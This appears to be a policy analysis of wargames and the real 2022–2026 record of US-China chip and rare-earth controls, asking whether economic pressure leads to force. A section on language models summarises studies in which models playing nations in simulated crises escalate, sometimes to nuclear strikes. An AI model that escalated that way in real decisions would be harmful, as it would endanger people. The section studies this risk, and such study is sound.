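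The experts found few measures that would help quickly. The US government could direct existing supplies to arms makers, but this wouldn't increase the supply of minerals. Even on optimistic assumptions, other suppliers might replace in the first year only about 10% of what America had been buying from China, and less for dysprosium. Stockpiles might not be in a usable form. The government held 291,000 metric tons of manganese ore in 2021, which is useful to steelmakers, but battery makers need other forms of manganese.

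The estimated loss to US GDP from a year without Chinese supplies is $1.6 billion for dysprosium, $154 million for neodymium and $96 million for manganese. These losses are tiny beside the $905 billion American loss in the MIT exercise. But the shortages would fall heavily on defence suppliers, and a president might respond to a halt in missile production much more forcefully than one would expect from the GDP loss.

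Blakemore and colleagues suggest that the United States could use export controls on semiconductors as leverage in the negotiations. If Washington has already banned all AI chip sales, it can no longer threaten to do so. It can still offer to lift the ban, but officials who believe the ban protects an American lead in AI won't want to. With a partial ban, the president can either threaten to tighten it or offer to lift it.

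In the second stage of the workshop, drought and extreme heat hit mines and refineries in several countries, including Australia and South Africa. Friendly producers would then be even more likely to keep scarce minerals for themselves. Blakemore and colleagues point out that close allies behaved this way during the 1973 oil embargo and the scramble for COVID-19 vaccines. The workshop's findings include no military options, but this is weak evidence about whether officials would consider them, because the workshop was about coping with a shortage.

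### How fast the conflicts grew

Gilboy and Heginbotham conclude that economic coercion could escalate rapidly. In their exercise, tariffs and sanctions drew retaliation in the first turn and spread across industries in the second. In the third, both sides considered much riskier measures. In the trade game, most teams avoided retaliation for the first part of the day.

The difference probably has more to do with the targets than with the measures. Canada and Europe wanted to keep their largest customer or a close ally. The MIT dispute was over Taiwan, and the American team was punishing China for something it had strong reasons to continue. An AI crisis would look more like the MIT exercise, because neither government is likely to give up a technology it considers vital to its security.

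"Rapidly" also needs care. A turn at MIT covered a year, so armed escorts for Taiwan's trade became American policy only after about two simulated years of economic conflict. Real governments can move much faster. Liu (2025) writes in *China's Long Economic War* that Beijing responded to new American chip restrictions in December 2024 by immediately banning exports of several metals. One-year turns do not show any quick exchange that might have ended the dispute or made it worse within a week.

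### When a precaution looks like an attack

The China team's sale of US financial assets led to the clearest misunderstanding in the MIT exercise. Gilboy and Heginbotham think the sale may have been defensive, but it added to a sense that China was on the offensive. Selling would have been a sensible precaution, because the American team froze some Chinese bank assets a year later and couldn't have frozen assets that China had already sold. But a large sale can also push down prices and hurt the country whose assets are being sold, so the American players understandably took it as a hostile act.

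Partners can also disagree about precautions. In the chip game, the US team wanted to move Taiwan's engineers to America to protect them, but the Taiwan team worried about losing them.

In the trade game, the Europe team did the reverse and gave a provocative move a friendly interpretation. After the American exercises around Greenland, the team announced that the exercises demonstrated NATO's strength and that it looked forward to joining future ones. The European players surely knew this wasn't the obvious reading, but they wanted a trade deal, and a quarrel over Greenland would have got in the way.

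A team's response to an ambiguous move may therefore depend on what it still hopes to get from the other side. A China team that hopes to buy chips again next year has a reason to overlook an American slight. If a chip ban looks permanent, that reason disappears, and a Chinese laboratory's emergency purchases or an American laboratory's new security measures may look more threatening to the other government.

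### Whether allies would join

Allies made a large difference in the MIT game. One of the American team's most effective moves was to offer its allies better trade and investment opportunities while it built support for wider sanctions. China's clumsy offer to Europe also helped the American team. The 2023 sanctions game also pointed to the need for a broad coalition, centred on the G7 group of large industrial democracies, to keep China from evading sanctions or retaliating effectively. The chip game had a similar result, but it is weaker evidence because its scoring rules favoured joint sanctions.

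Research on real governments suggests that the MIT allies may have been too cooperative. *Economic Deterrence in a China Contingency*, a RAND report by Shatz, Hafner and colleagues (2025), examines what Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom would do if China seemed likely to blockade or invade Taiwan within three to six months. It concludes that these allies are highly unlikely to join preemptive measures without strong American pressure and leadership. Japan could impose sanctions fairly quickly, but its leaders would worry about retaliation and the safety of Japanese people and property in China. Australia would try other kinds of pressure first.

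CNAS's *Whither the Coalition?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about Singapore, India and Germany, based largely on interviews and discussions with people in those countries and elsewhere in Europe. Sanctioning China before it acted was unpopular in all three. Germany depends heavily on exports to China, Singapore would mainly want to stay out of the dispute, and India's imports from China far exceed the exports it could threaten to withhold. Many of the people CNAS consulted also doubted the Trump administration's commitment to Taiwan.

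CNAS expects many foreign firms to comply with American sanctions even if their own countries impose none, because they don't want to lose access to the dollar. Their compliance would require aggressive American enforcement.

CNAS found that support for sanctions disappears quickly if people think Taiwan started the conflict. If the crisis began with an American rule meant to keep China from reaching AGI, some allies might well think Washington had started it. Neither study covers the Netherlands, whose cooperation matters most for an equipment ban. It would be useful to add a live player for the Dutch government, with its own voters to answer to and exports to protect, alongside the American and Chinese teams.

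### Heavy sanctions early, or pressure in steps

Drawing on the MIT exercise, Gilboy and Heginbotham argue that gradual sanctions weaken deterrence and that imposing heavy sanctions early and all at once would probably have the greatest effect. They want the United States to choose its targets in advance, in a plan modelled on the Cold War plan for nuclear war, and to warn China publicly about what it could face.

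Some made-up numbers show the logic. Suppose control over Taiwan's trade is worth 50 to China, and the United States has five sets of sanctions that would each cost China 15. If Washington convincingly threatens all five beforehand, China would lose 75 to gain 50, so it leaves Taiwan alone. If Washington imposes them one at a time, China has to decide at each step whether to give up 50 to avoid losing another 15, and each time it carries on. It ends up 25 worse off than if it had never started, and Taiwan still loses control of its trade. (This assumes that China doesn't see the later sanctions coming and can't recover its earlier losses by giving in.)

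Imposing everything at once is less useful if China has already acted. If the loss of 75 is permanent, China gains nothing by giving up the 50. It has a reason to comply only if lifting the sanctions would give back more than 50. On these numbers, it is better to threaten heavy sanctions early than to impose them, and better to use sanctions whose damage stops when they end. Chip bans don't fit that second condition well, because lifting them doesn't give China back the months it has lost in a race.

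The MIT exercise doesn't show whether a large initial package of sanctions would have worked, because the American team increased its sanctions year by year. That gradual pressure failed to make China back down quickly, but starting with a large package might have produced the "murder-suicide package" in 2025.

In *Hit It with Your Best Shot*, Kilcrease (2026) studies 20 cases of American economic pressure and recommends a campaign that officials adjust as the target and markets respond. The pressure should be strong enough to have a political effect but not so strong that it hardens the target's resolve. Officials should also decide beforehand what would count as failure. This would be a good requirement for an exercise, because a team that has to write down when it will admit that a chip ban has failed, and what it will do next, has to think about whether to use force before it is angry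 or short of time.

Bromley and Freymann (2024), in *On Day One*, agree that Washington should prepare publicly for a Taiwan crisis but reject using sanctions to force a sudden, complete break with China. They think such a break wouldn't serve American interests and that China would probably withstand it. They instead propose a plan to start a process of decoupling on the first day of a crisis, as part of a wider programme of economic recovery.

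Gradual sanctions and sudden, heavy ones also have different risks in an AI race. Gradual controls give Chinese companies time to stockpile chips and find other suppliers, and could push China past the point at which it prefers to attack without anyone noticing that the point had been crossed. A sudden total ban gives the companies less time to prepare but may cross that point on the first day. A public threat of a total ban could deter China from a specific act, such as a blockade of Taiwan. If the United States instead threatens to impose the ban when China gets close to AGI, China can avoid the ban only by giving up the race, and it has a strong reason to buy as many chips as it can first.

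## Experiments that count economic and military choices

The American team in MIT's exercise went from sanctions to armed escorts in three turns, but MIT ran the game only once. A different group of thirty experts might have stopped at sanctions, or sent warships in the first year. To learn how often players make each choice, researchers have to run a game many times and give everyone the same list of options, so that moves can be compared across games.

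Researchers can compare groups of players. If they assign players at random and change one fact in one group's briefing, any difference in what the groups choose may be due to that fact or to chance. Suppose five out of ten teams ban chip exports in one group and three out of ten in the other. If the briefing made no difference and 40% of all such teams favour a ban, a gap at least that large would still appear about half the time.

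Counting choices has drawbacks, though. Players who choose from a fixed list can't invent a partial ban or offer to trade chips for minerals. Someone also has to decide how severe each option is, usually before the first game.

### Players who mix their tools

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two randomised exercises from early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, whose ally Orange State had a maritime dispute with Purple State, a nuclear-armed rival. CSIS invented the countries so that players would bring in fewer of their views about the United States and China. One group learned how far Purple had built AI into its national security system, while the other knew that Purple had such AI but not how Purple used it.

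In the first round, each player picked three responses from a list of 24, with six each of diplomatic, informational, military and economic options, graded from 1 to 6 by how escalatory they were. No player relied on only one type of tool, and over 60% in each group combined "multiple" types, which presumably means three different ones.

Much of this apparently strong preference for mixing economic pressure with other measures comes from the list of options. A player choosing three options at random would mix types 96% of the time, because only 80 of the 2,024 possible sets come from a single type, and would cover three types 43% of the time. CSIS had also asked the players to craft a response using several instruments. When they discussed the crisis, both groups were most interested in combining diplomacy with extra surveillance of Purple's forces, and CSIS's account of those discussions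 doesn't mention sanctions.

CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups in the types of tools they chose or how severe their choices were. It concluded that the rival's level of AI had no observable effect on strategy. But with about 14 players in each group, only a very large effect would have been visible. If 60% of one group and 30% of the other had chosen sanctions, a standard test would have missed the difference more often than not.

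Not knowing how Purple used AI may have affected players' choices. Players who didn't know made 60% of their choices at level 3, the middle of the scale, compared with 36% in the other group. They also chose significantly more aggressive military responses in the third round, after Purple had launched widespread conventional strikes. Some argued for escalating to de-escalate. Secrecy about AI may therefore matter more once fighting has begun.

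CSIS scripted Purple's attacks, so its results, like those of RAND's exercises, can't show whether economic pressure led to the fighting. Once the fighting began, CSIS asked the players only for military responses.

In the National Security Institute's Taiwan game, a live team played China. The human American team imposed sanctions more widely than the AI team did, and it also threatened force, carried out offensive cyber operations and escorted ships through the Taiwan Strait. China backed down, but nobody can tell which of these moves persuaded it, or whether sanctions would have worked without the threats. The China players were not fully separated from the American team's meetings, so they may have known more about its intentions than Beijing would.

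When a team orders sanctions and warships together, the sanctions don't replace force or precede it. An experiment could separate the two by letting some teams use only sanctions, others only military moves, and others both. Each team would play against a live opponent who doesn't know about the restrictions.

### Taiwan and Ukraine: mostly military choices

CSIS's *Shadow Risk* reports on 20 simulations from late 2021 in which teams played the United States and China in a crisis over the Taiwanese island of Kinmen. China had been applying military, economic and diplomatic pressure for several years. In ten simulations, the American team could choose long-term military measures, such as gradually enlarging its forces in the region. In the other ten, it could choose only measures that would take effect within 30 days. CSIS built the comparison around military options, so the results don't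 show how many teams would have preferred sanctions.

Half of the teams limited to immediate measures recommended announcing that the United States would escort commercial ships and aircraft to Kinmen. Teams with long-term options most often announced a future increase in American forces. In the second round, teams that had put off a response tended to escalate, often out of proportion to what China had done, while most of the others chose something milder than before.

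Part of this reversal could have arisen because teams that began with a mild response had more room to escalate. But CSIS also compared the Americans' second-round moves with China's first-round moves, and the gap was still larger for teams with long-term options.

As with those options, a president can announce an equipment ban now and wait years for it to take effect. If officials use a ban to put off a harder decision, they may react more strongly when China keeps pressing. Unlike a promise of future deployments, though, a ban harms China's industry.

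CSIS came closer to measuring how players value each kind of move when it ran three Ukraine simulations in late March 2022, described in *The Coming Storm*. More than 60 experienced players took the sides of Russia and a US-led NATO. They chose responses from a list and scored each choice from 1 to 10, once for expected usefulness and once for risk of escalation.

In the planning round, NATO teams rated their choices an average of 4.8 for usefulness and 4.1 for risk. After a missile strike on a NATO supply depot in Poland, the averages were 4.9 and 5.8. Players now rated their choices higher for risk than for usefulness, although a point on one scale may not be equivalent to a point on the other. CSIS explains the change with prospect theory, the idea that people accept more risk to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A government that believes it is losing its lead in AI might do the same.

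These averages combine everything the NATO teams chose, so they aren't ratings of sanctions. In every round, the most popular choices that CSIS reports were military. At first, 29% of teams wanted to send Ukraine more weapons and 20% wanted stronger air and missile defences. After a chemical attack near the Polish border, 54% favoured a large mobilisation and 17% favoured a strike on Russian forces in Ukraine, so at most 29% chose anything else on the list, including any economic measures.

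Economic measures therefore weren't the experienced players' first choice here, but Western governments had already imposed heavy sanctions on Russia, so the players had fewer left to add. The percentages also cover only preferred options, and a team that preferred to send weapons might have wanted more sanctions as well. In an AI crisis that began with most chip sales already banned, American players could also have fewer economic measures left to add.

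### What the language models of 2023 did

Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can play a game hundreds of times in a few hours. This solves the problem of small samples, but running one model a thousand times also repeats whatever bias it has, so the result can be very precise and still wrong. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) compares this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

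In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model play eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, a country could choose up to three actions from a list of 27 and send any number of messages. The researchers ran each of five models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, ten times in each of three scenarios. One scenario began with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one with no incident.

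They then scored every action by its category:

| Category | Examples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| De-escalation | Peace talks, trade agreements | −2 |
| Status quo | Waiting, sending a message | 0 |
| Posturing | Military exercises, supplying weapons | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | Trade restrictions, cyberattacks on infrastructure, public criticism | 12 |
| Violent escalation | Blockading basic supplies, full invasion | 28 |
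| Nuclear escalation | Tactical strike, full nuclear attack | 60 |

The models didn't see these scores, only a short description of each action. Trade restrictions were described as showing disapproval and increasing tension, which fits a diplomatic protest better than a ban meant to stop a rival from building AGI. Under the simulation's fixed rules, a trade restriction cost the target 3% of its GDP and the sender 1%, but didn't reduce the target's military capacity. A model had little reason to expect that a restriction would leave its country defenceless, so the simulation largely left out the pressure on the target to act before it was too late, which might make a real chip ban dangerous.

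All five models escalated to some degree. In the scenario without an incident, 11% of GPT-3.5's actions were non-violent escalation and 2% were violent escalation, and it occasionally used nuclear weapons. About 5% of GPT-4's actions were non-violent escalation, and none were violent escalation. After an invasion, Llama-2 chose violent actions more than twice as often as non-violent escalation. A base version of GPT-4, without the training to follow instructions and avoid harm, used nuclear weapons more often than conventional violence.

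These totals group trade restrictions with cyberattacks and nuclear weapons programmes, so a high rate of non-violent escalation doesn't show that a model often chose sanctions. The models are also long out of date. The research is now most useful for its design, which *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted with a different list of actions to study legal and moral risks.

Models of that period were poor substitutes for officials. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same US-China crisis to 107 national security experts and to simulated teams run by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 13 about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on only eight. Both models chose economic incentives more often than the experts did. Telling the models that every player was a strict pacifist, or that every player was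 an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to their choices. Giving a simulated Chinese leader a biography might have just as little effect.

### Newer models, and rules that reward force

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, each of the two models chose one step from a 30-step escalation ladder without seeing the other's choice. Every step had a numerical value. Limited sanctions were 20, comprehensive sanctions 30 and the next step, military exercises and deployments, 40. A full-scale conventional assault was 80 and a first tactical nuclear strike 450. The models were shown descriptions of the steps but not their values.

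At least one side reached nuclear threats in every game, and tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of them, so there was no game in which both sides stopped at sanctions. But a model that tried to stop there would have been at a disadvantage, because the side that chose the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two steps. A country that answered military exercises with comprehensive sanctions lost territory, and it couldn't combine the two because it had only one action per turn.

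In one scenario, two countries competed for the last accessible rare earth deposits. Whichever held more territory after 15 turns would get all of them, so the models couldn't win by economic means. GPT-5.2 won both of its games in this scenario and used tactical nuclear weapons in each. These games are very little evidence of how a government would respond to a mineral ban, because the rules made the shortage a fight over land.

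Payne's results on deadlines are more relevant to an AI race. GPT-5.2's highest step in a game had a median value of 175 when the scenario set no deadline and 900 when it did. Models that expected to lose on a known date became far more willing to escalate, as the theory of preventive war predicts. Payne points out that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not explain the whole change. It would be simple to run the same scenario with and without a deadline.

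League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that goals can matter as well. They let AI players describe their own moves in a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The players avoided war in the first two versions, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third version, that side was also given the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear war followed. Each version was run only a few times. Unlike Payne's game, theirs had no list of moves, so the researchers can't say whether goals or lists explain the different results. An instruction to "reach AGI first" might likewise do more than a chip ban to start a simulated war.

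*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, on four simulations designed for students at American universities. The models received the same briefings and options. One simulation covered the trade war between the United States and China and tensions over Taiwan, with roles for both countries, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and Australia.

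In each round, every player had to choose one economic, one security and one political action, so nobody could use sanctions in place of a military move. The experiment can therefore show which economic measures players choose and how severe those measures are, but not whether players prefer them to force.

The wording of the economic actions chosen across the four simulations suggests that Claude, Mistral and Qwen leaned toward sanctions and interference with supply chains, while ChatGPT, Gemini and the students preferred to align their policies with those of others. In 2023, GPT-4 offered incentives while human experts imposed sanctions, so whether people or models are more coercive seems to depend on which people and which models take part. An official who asked two of these systems how to respond to a mineral ban might get a coercive answer from one and a conciliatory answer from the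 other.

Solopova and colleagues found no significant difference in severity between economic, security and political choices. Every model chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. Agreement with the students fell from 25–54% of choices in the first round to 16–33% in the second. Retaliation would appear in the later rounds, so the models were least like the students when a researcher would most want to use them as a substitute. The student sample was small, with 63 decisions in the first round across all four simulations.

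### Scales that assume the answer

Designers of these experiments disagree widely about how severe an economic move is.

| Study | Economic move | Military moves on the same scale |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Trade restrictions: 12 | Military exercises: 4; full invasion: 28 |
| Payne | Comprehensive sanctions: 30 | Exercises and deployments: 40; full-scale assault: 80 |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Economic punishment: one aggressive action | Invasion or attack: one aggressive action |
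| CSIS (2023 games) | Six options, from 1 to 6 | Six options, from 1 to 6 |

Rivera and colleagues would count a team that stops holding military exercises and imposes sanctions instead as escalating, while Payne would count it as de-escalating. Lamparth and colleagues would count economic punishment as just as aggressive as an invasion. They call their classification subjective and use it only to compare humans with models, which is reasonable, but nobody could use it to judge whether sanctions are safer than war.

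Adding up scores is also a problem because, in the system used by Rivera and colleagues, a country that imposes three trade restrictions in a day scores 36, more than a country that launches one full invasion. Five restrictions score as much as one nuclear attack. The researchers tested two other sets of numbers but still scored trade restrictions as non-violent escalation.

All these scales rate a move by its type, but the question about chip bans is what they lead to. If an American ban leads China to invade Taiwan two turns later, Rivera and colleagues' scale gives the United States 12 points and China 28. The ban still looks mild because the invasion is scored as a separate, more serious decision by China. A researcher who reports that American players "preferred less escalatory options" because they chose sanctions is only repeating the scale designer's opinion that sanctions are less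 escalatory.

Counting what the target does next would be better. Suppose, in an invented example, that China's players use force within two turns of 40 out of 200 chip bans, and of 20 out of 200 similar moments without a ban. Force is then twice as common after a ban, a difference that chance would rarely produce, and no one has had to give the ban a score. The moments would need to be similar because American players are more likely to ban chips when relations are already bad. Organisers could ensure this by deciding at random when a ban is available. Rivera and colleagues have published their data, so someone could make a rough count of what followed each trade restriction, though it would describe the models of 2023.

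Organisers who still want a scale could have the targeted side score each move. In CSIS's Ukraine games, players scored the risk of their own moves, but the side that orders a ban may be a poor judge of how threatening it looks. The people playing China could score each American move as soon as they learn of it, before they choose a response. Payne's ladder puts an exchange of artillery fire at twice the level of comprehensive sanctions. If the China players rated a total chip ban above the artillery exchange, the organisers would have a good reason to move the ban up the ladder.

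## What happened when such moves were made in reality

Unlike players in a game, governments that ban chip exports face real consequences if they misjudge the response, so their choices offer a check on some of the games' results. The record is short, because the United States and China began using chip and mineral controls against each other in earnest in 2022, and they have not fought a war since. People who argue that economic pressure leads to force therefore usually start with a much older case.

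### The oil embargo on Japan

In 1941, Japan bought about 80% of its oil from the United States and needed it for a long war in China. Washington had tried milder measures the year before. It restricted aviation fuel and then, when Japanese troops entered northern Indochina, banned exports of scrap iron. The steps from there to war took less than five months:

- In late July 1941, Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, within reach of British Malaya and the oil of the Dutch East Indies.
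- On 26 July, President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States. Britain and the Dutch government in exile did the same.
- In August, American officials declined to release the frozen money for oil purchases, and shipments stopped.
- On 6 September, Japan's leaders agreed to finish preparing for war by late October while their diplomats kept negotiating.
- In November, Japan offered to leave southern Indochina if oil sales resumed. The American reply of 26 November asked it to leave China as well.
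- On 7 December, Japanese aircraft attacked the US fleet at Pearl Harbor, and Japan began invading British, Dutch and American territories in Asia.

Japan's oil stocks would have lasted less than two years, and its forces used up part of them every week the talks went on. This is one of the clearest examples of a government that expected to be weaker if it waited.

Historians still disagree about how much the embargo explains and about what Roosevelt intended. Jonathan Utley argues in *Going to War with Japan* (1985) that officials below the president turned a flexible freeze into a complete embargo. Waldo Heinrichs, in *Threshold of War* (1988), thinks Roosevelt wanted firm pressure, partly to discourage Japan from attacking the Soviet Union, which was then fighting for survival against Germany. If Utley is right, exercises leave out a real danger, because they include no junior officials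 who could turn an American player's limited freeze into a total one.

The other dispute is whether the embargo caused the war or only brought it forward. Kilcrease writes that it provoked Japan into attacking, but Japan's leaders had decided in early July, before the freeze, to expand southward even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Michael Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987) traces the conflict to a long effort by Japanese officers to make the empire self-sufficient. On that account, fear of being cut off had been pushing Japan toward conquest for years before the embargo. Kilcrease similarly writes that between the world wars, the threat of sanctions may have persuaded some governments that conquest was a safer way to get resources than trade.

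In both accounts the embargo moved Japan closer to using force, though by much less if Japan was already heading that way. Neither account transfers easily to chips. A data centre cut off from new chips can keep using the ones it has, whereas a navy uses up its oil. Japan could also have got its oil back by giving up its conquests. Its leaders found those terms unacceptable, but technology denial offers no equivalent terms.

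### When the sender turns to force

Kilcrease's 2026 CNAS study of 20 cases of American economic pressure only mentions the embargo on Japan, because it covers disputes short of total war. That rule excludes any case in which pressure led to an attack like Pearl Harbor and then total war. Copeland's sample has the opposite fault, because it includes only crises and wars. Kilcrease's cases include embargoes on Cuba, South Africa, Libya and Iraq, sanctions on Iran, Russia, Venezuela and North Korea, four campaigns of technology denial, and five of trade coercion. Kilcrease rates each a success, a failure or mixed, according to whether the United States achieved its stated goal.

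The study helps show what the sender does when economic pressure fails, a question that most of the theory neglects. Iran and Venezuela are the clearest cases. Sanctions helped bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear agreement, which Kilcrease counts as a success. After abandoning the agreement, the United States did not get what it wanted even with "maximum pressure", and it turned to direct military action.

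In Venezuela, the Biden administration eased sanctions in return for promises about elections. President Nicolás Maduro's government then held a fraudulent vote in 2024, and Washington reimposed most of the sanctions. The second Trump administration tightened them, used the navy to intercept oil tankers, and in early 2026 attacked Caracas and seized Maduro. The navy was to keep stopping sanctioned tankers. MIT's players made a similar move when they sent escorts to protect Taiwan's trade, though in Venezuela the warships were there to stop trade.

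Washington ruled out force against Russia and North Korea, which both have nuclear weapons, because it feared escalation. China has them too, so an American president whose chip ban on China had failed would have much stronger reasons for restraint than one dealing with Venezuela. That president might see sabotage or a cyberattack as a way to act without the same risk of escalation.

The United States eventually used force against both Iran and Venezuela after sanctioning them, but that doesn't mean the sanctions made force more likely. Without them, Washington might have attacked sooner. Kilcrease leaves open whether military action complemented the economic pressure or showed that it had failed. RAND's published exercises don't settle whether governments turn to force when economic pressure disappoints them, but these two cases show that at least some American governments do.

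### From the first chip ban to the Busan truce

On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration barred the sale to any user in China, civilian or military, of advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The rules also affected allies. Kilcrease describes how Taiwanese and South Korean chip factories in China nearly shut down before Washington exempted them.

China's first response was mild. It complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022, while Chinese companies stockpiled and looked for ways round the rules. Beijing did not announce licence requirements for gallium and germanium exports until July 2023. The Dutch government had just published its own limits on lithography machines, so it isn't clear which measure China was answering. An exercise whose timeline ended in early 2023 would have shown China absorbing the loss.

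Kilcrease thinks Beijing was holding back while it built up its own economic weapons. These included an Unreliable Entity List, which it created in response to the American blacklist and seldom used at first. But in December 2024, one day after Washington tightened its chip rules and expanded its blacklist, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Global Times notes that the same notice banned sales of any dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users.

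The next exchange began when President Trump announced tariffs in April 2025. Two days later, China required licences for seven rare earths. It also barred dual-use exports to 16 American entities, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), and put 11 American entities on its unreliable entity list, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026). This is weak evidence about chip bans, because China was responding to a tax on nearly everything it sold to America, but it shows how quickly Beijing could now act. Washington bargained, and that July it dropped a licence requirement on chip-design software in return for magnets.

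On 29 September 2025, the US Commerce Department extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Kilcrease reports that this "affiliates rule" could have covered over 20,000 Chinese entities. Ten days later, China announced its widest mineral controls so far, which added five more rare earths and covered foreign products made with Chinese material. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) adds that Beijing restricted lithium battery technology and some industrial diamonds at the same time.

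Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. Each government suspended its newest measure for a year but left its older ones largely in place. Companies on both sides were still affected by the US chip controls of 2022 and China's rare-earth licensing rules of April 2025.

### From Busan to the end of 2026

In December 2025, Washington decided to let Nvidia sell the H200 to selected Chinese customers, relaxing a chip control that it had not suspended at Busan. Camba notes that the permission came with a fee. Beijing still discouraged its companies from relying on the chips.

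The truce survived 2026, but both governments kept testing it. Trump went to Beijing in May, and Xi to Washington in September. The two meetings produced new bodies for trade and investment, a plan for US$30 billion of tariff cuts, better communication about AI risks and an extension of the truce (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

In early June, between the two summits, the Pentagon added Alibaba, the carmaker BYD and other companies to its list of Chinese military companies, as Frontado (2026) reported in *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*. On 22 June, China barred the supply of Chinese-origin goods to two American rare-earth firms, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. *China Targets the U.S. Rare Earth Comeback* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), treats the ban as retaliation for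 the listings. The timing is consistent with this, but Beijing also had another motive, since the two firms had received more federal money than any others to end American dependence on Chinese rare earths.

FDD was premature in declaring the truce over, and the damage to the two firms was limited. Both had already moved away from direct Chinese suppliers, and neither reported immediate disruption. The larger effect may be on companies in Australia, Brazil or Malaysia, which must now wonder whether China will punish them for supplying an American refinery.

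Washington had meanwhile held back a stronger measure. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and over 100 other companies to the Entity List, but that the administration delayed the listings to avoid friction with Beijing. Such restraint is easy to miss in a record of moves and responses, and it seems to be what games, with their bias toward action, are worst at producing.

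In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. No public trade penalty for this seems to have followed by early December. The Commerce Department did blacklist an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore on 24 November, along with companies linked to the data-centre firm Megaspeed, but coding the listing as a response to distillation would be a mistake. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) gives the reason as a risk of passing AI chips to China, and dates the investigation of Megaspeed to 2024. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the rule does not allege that any diversion took place.

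The Busan suspensions were due to end in November. On 9 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) kept the affiliates rule on hold until 10 January 2027, and China extended its rare-earth suspension to the same date. A week later, Washington issued its rule on overseas data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licences for AI chips in data centres anywhere in the world that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for most sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

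China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the US persisted, as Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that the meeting produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology. Five days after the meeting, on the day of the Megaspeed listing, China extended its suspension of the gallium ban.

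### How the targets answered

| Move | Main answer | Delay | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, October 2022 | Stockpiling, redesign and smuggling; later, gallium and germanium licences | Nine months for the licences | Work around, then retaliate in kind |
| US chip rules and blacklist, December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony | One day | Retaliate in kind |
| US tariffs, April 2025 | Rare-earth licences and blacklists | Two days | Retaliate in kind |
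| Chinese rare-earth licences, April 2025 | Chip-design software traded for magnets | Three months | Bargain |
| US affiliates rule, September 2025 | Wider rare-earth controls | Ten days | Retaliate in kind |
| Chinese rare-earth controls, October 2025 | Both sides suspend their newest measures | About a month | Bargain |
| Pentagon list, June 2026 | Ban on supplies to two US firms | Two weeks | Retaliate in kind |
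| US data-centre rule, November 2026 | Threat of countermeasures; gallium suspension extended | One day for the threat | Absorb, so far |

None of these responses was a blockade, a cyberattack or an invasion. Both governments constantly run cyber operations against each other, and some theft of AI secrets may well be a response to chip controls, but nobody outside the two governments can link a particular intrusion to a particular rule.

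The closest case to cross-domain retaliation came earlier and fell on a third country. In December 2018, Canada detained Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, at American request in a case about sanctions on Iran. China responded by detaining two Canadians for nearly three years. Kilcrease calls the espionage charges against them a sham. China responded to an arrest with arrests, but used economic measures when Washington blacklisted Huawei itself in 2019. An exercise that lets the American team prosecute executives might therefore produce harsher retaliation than one that only lets it ban exports.

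The delays suggest that most games run too slowly. Turns in Intelligence Rising and at MIT lasted a year or more, but since late 2024 Beijing has usually answered within days. Quick answers may be dangerous because officials have less time to work out what the other side meant. But speed may also have helped with the affiliates rule and the mineral controls, since a deal to suspend both came within about six weeks of the first, before either had done lasting damage.

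China held back when it had few good economic weapons and retaliated in kind once it had them. This could mean that economic retaliation gave China an alternative to fighting, or that the Chinese government never considered fighting.

### Did the controls slow Chinese AI?

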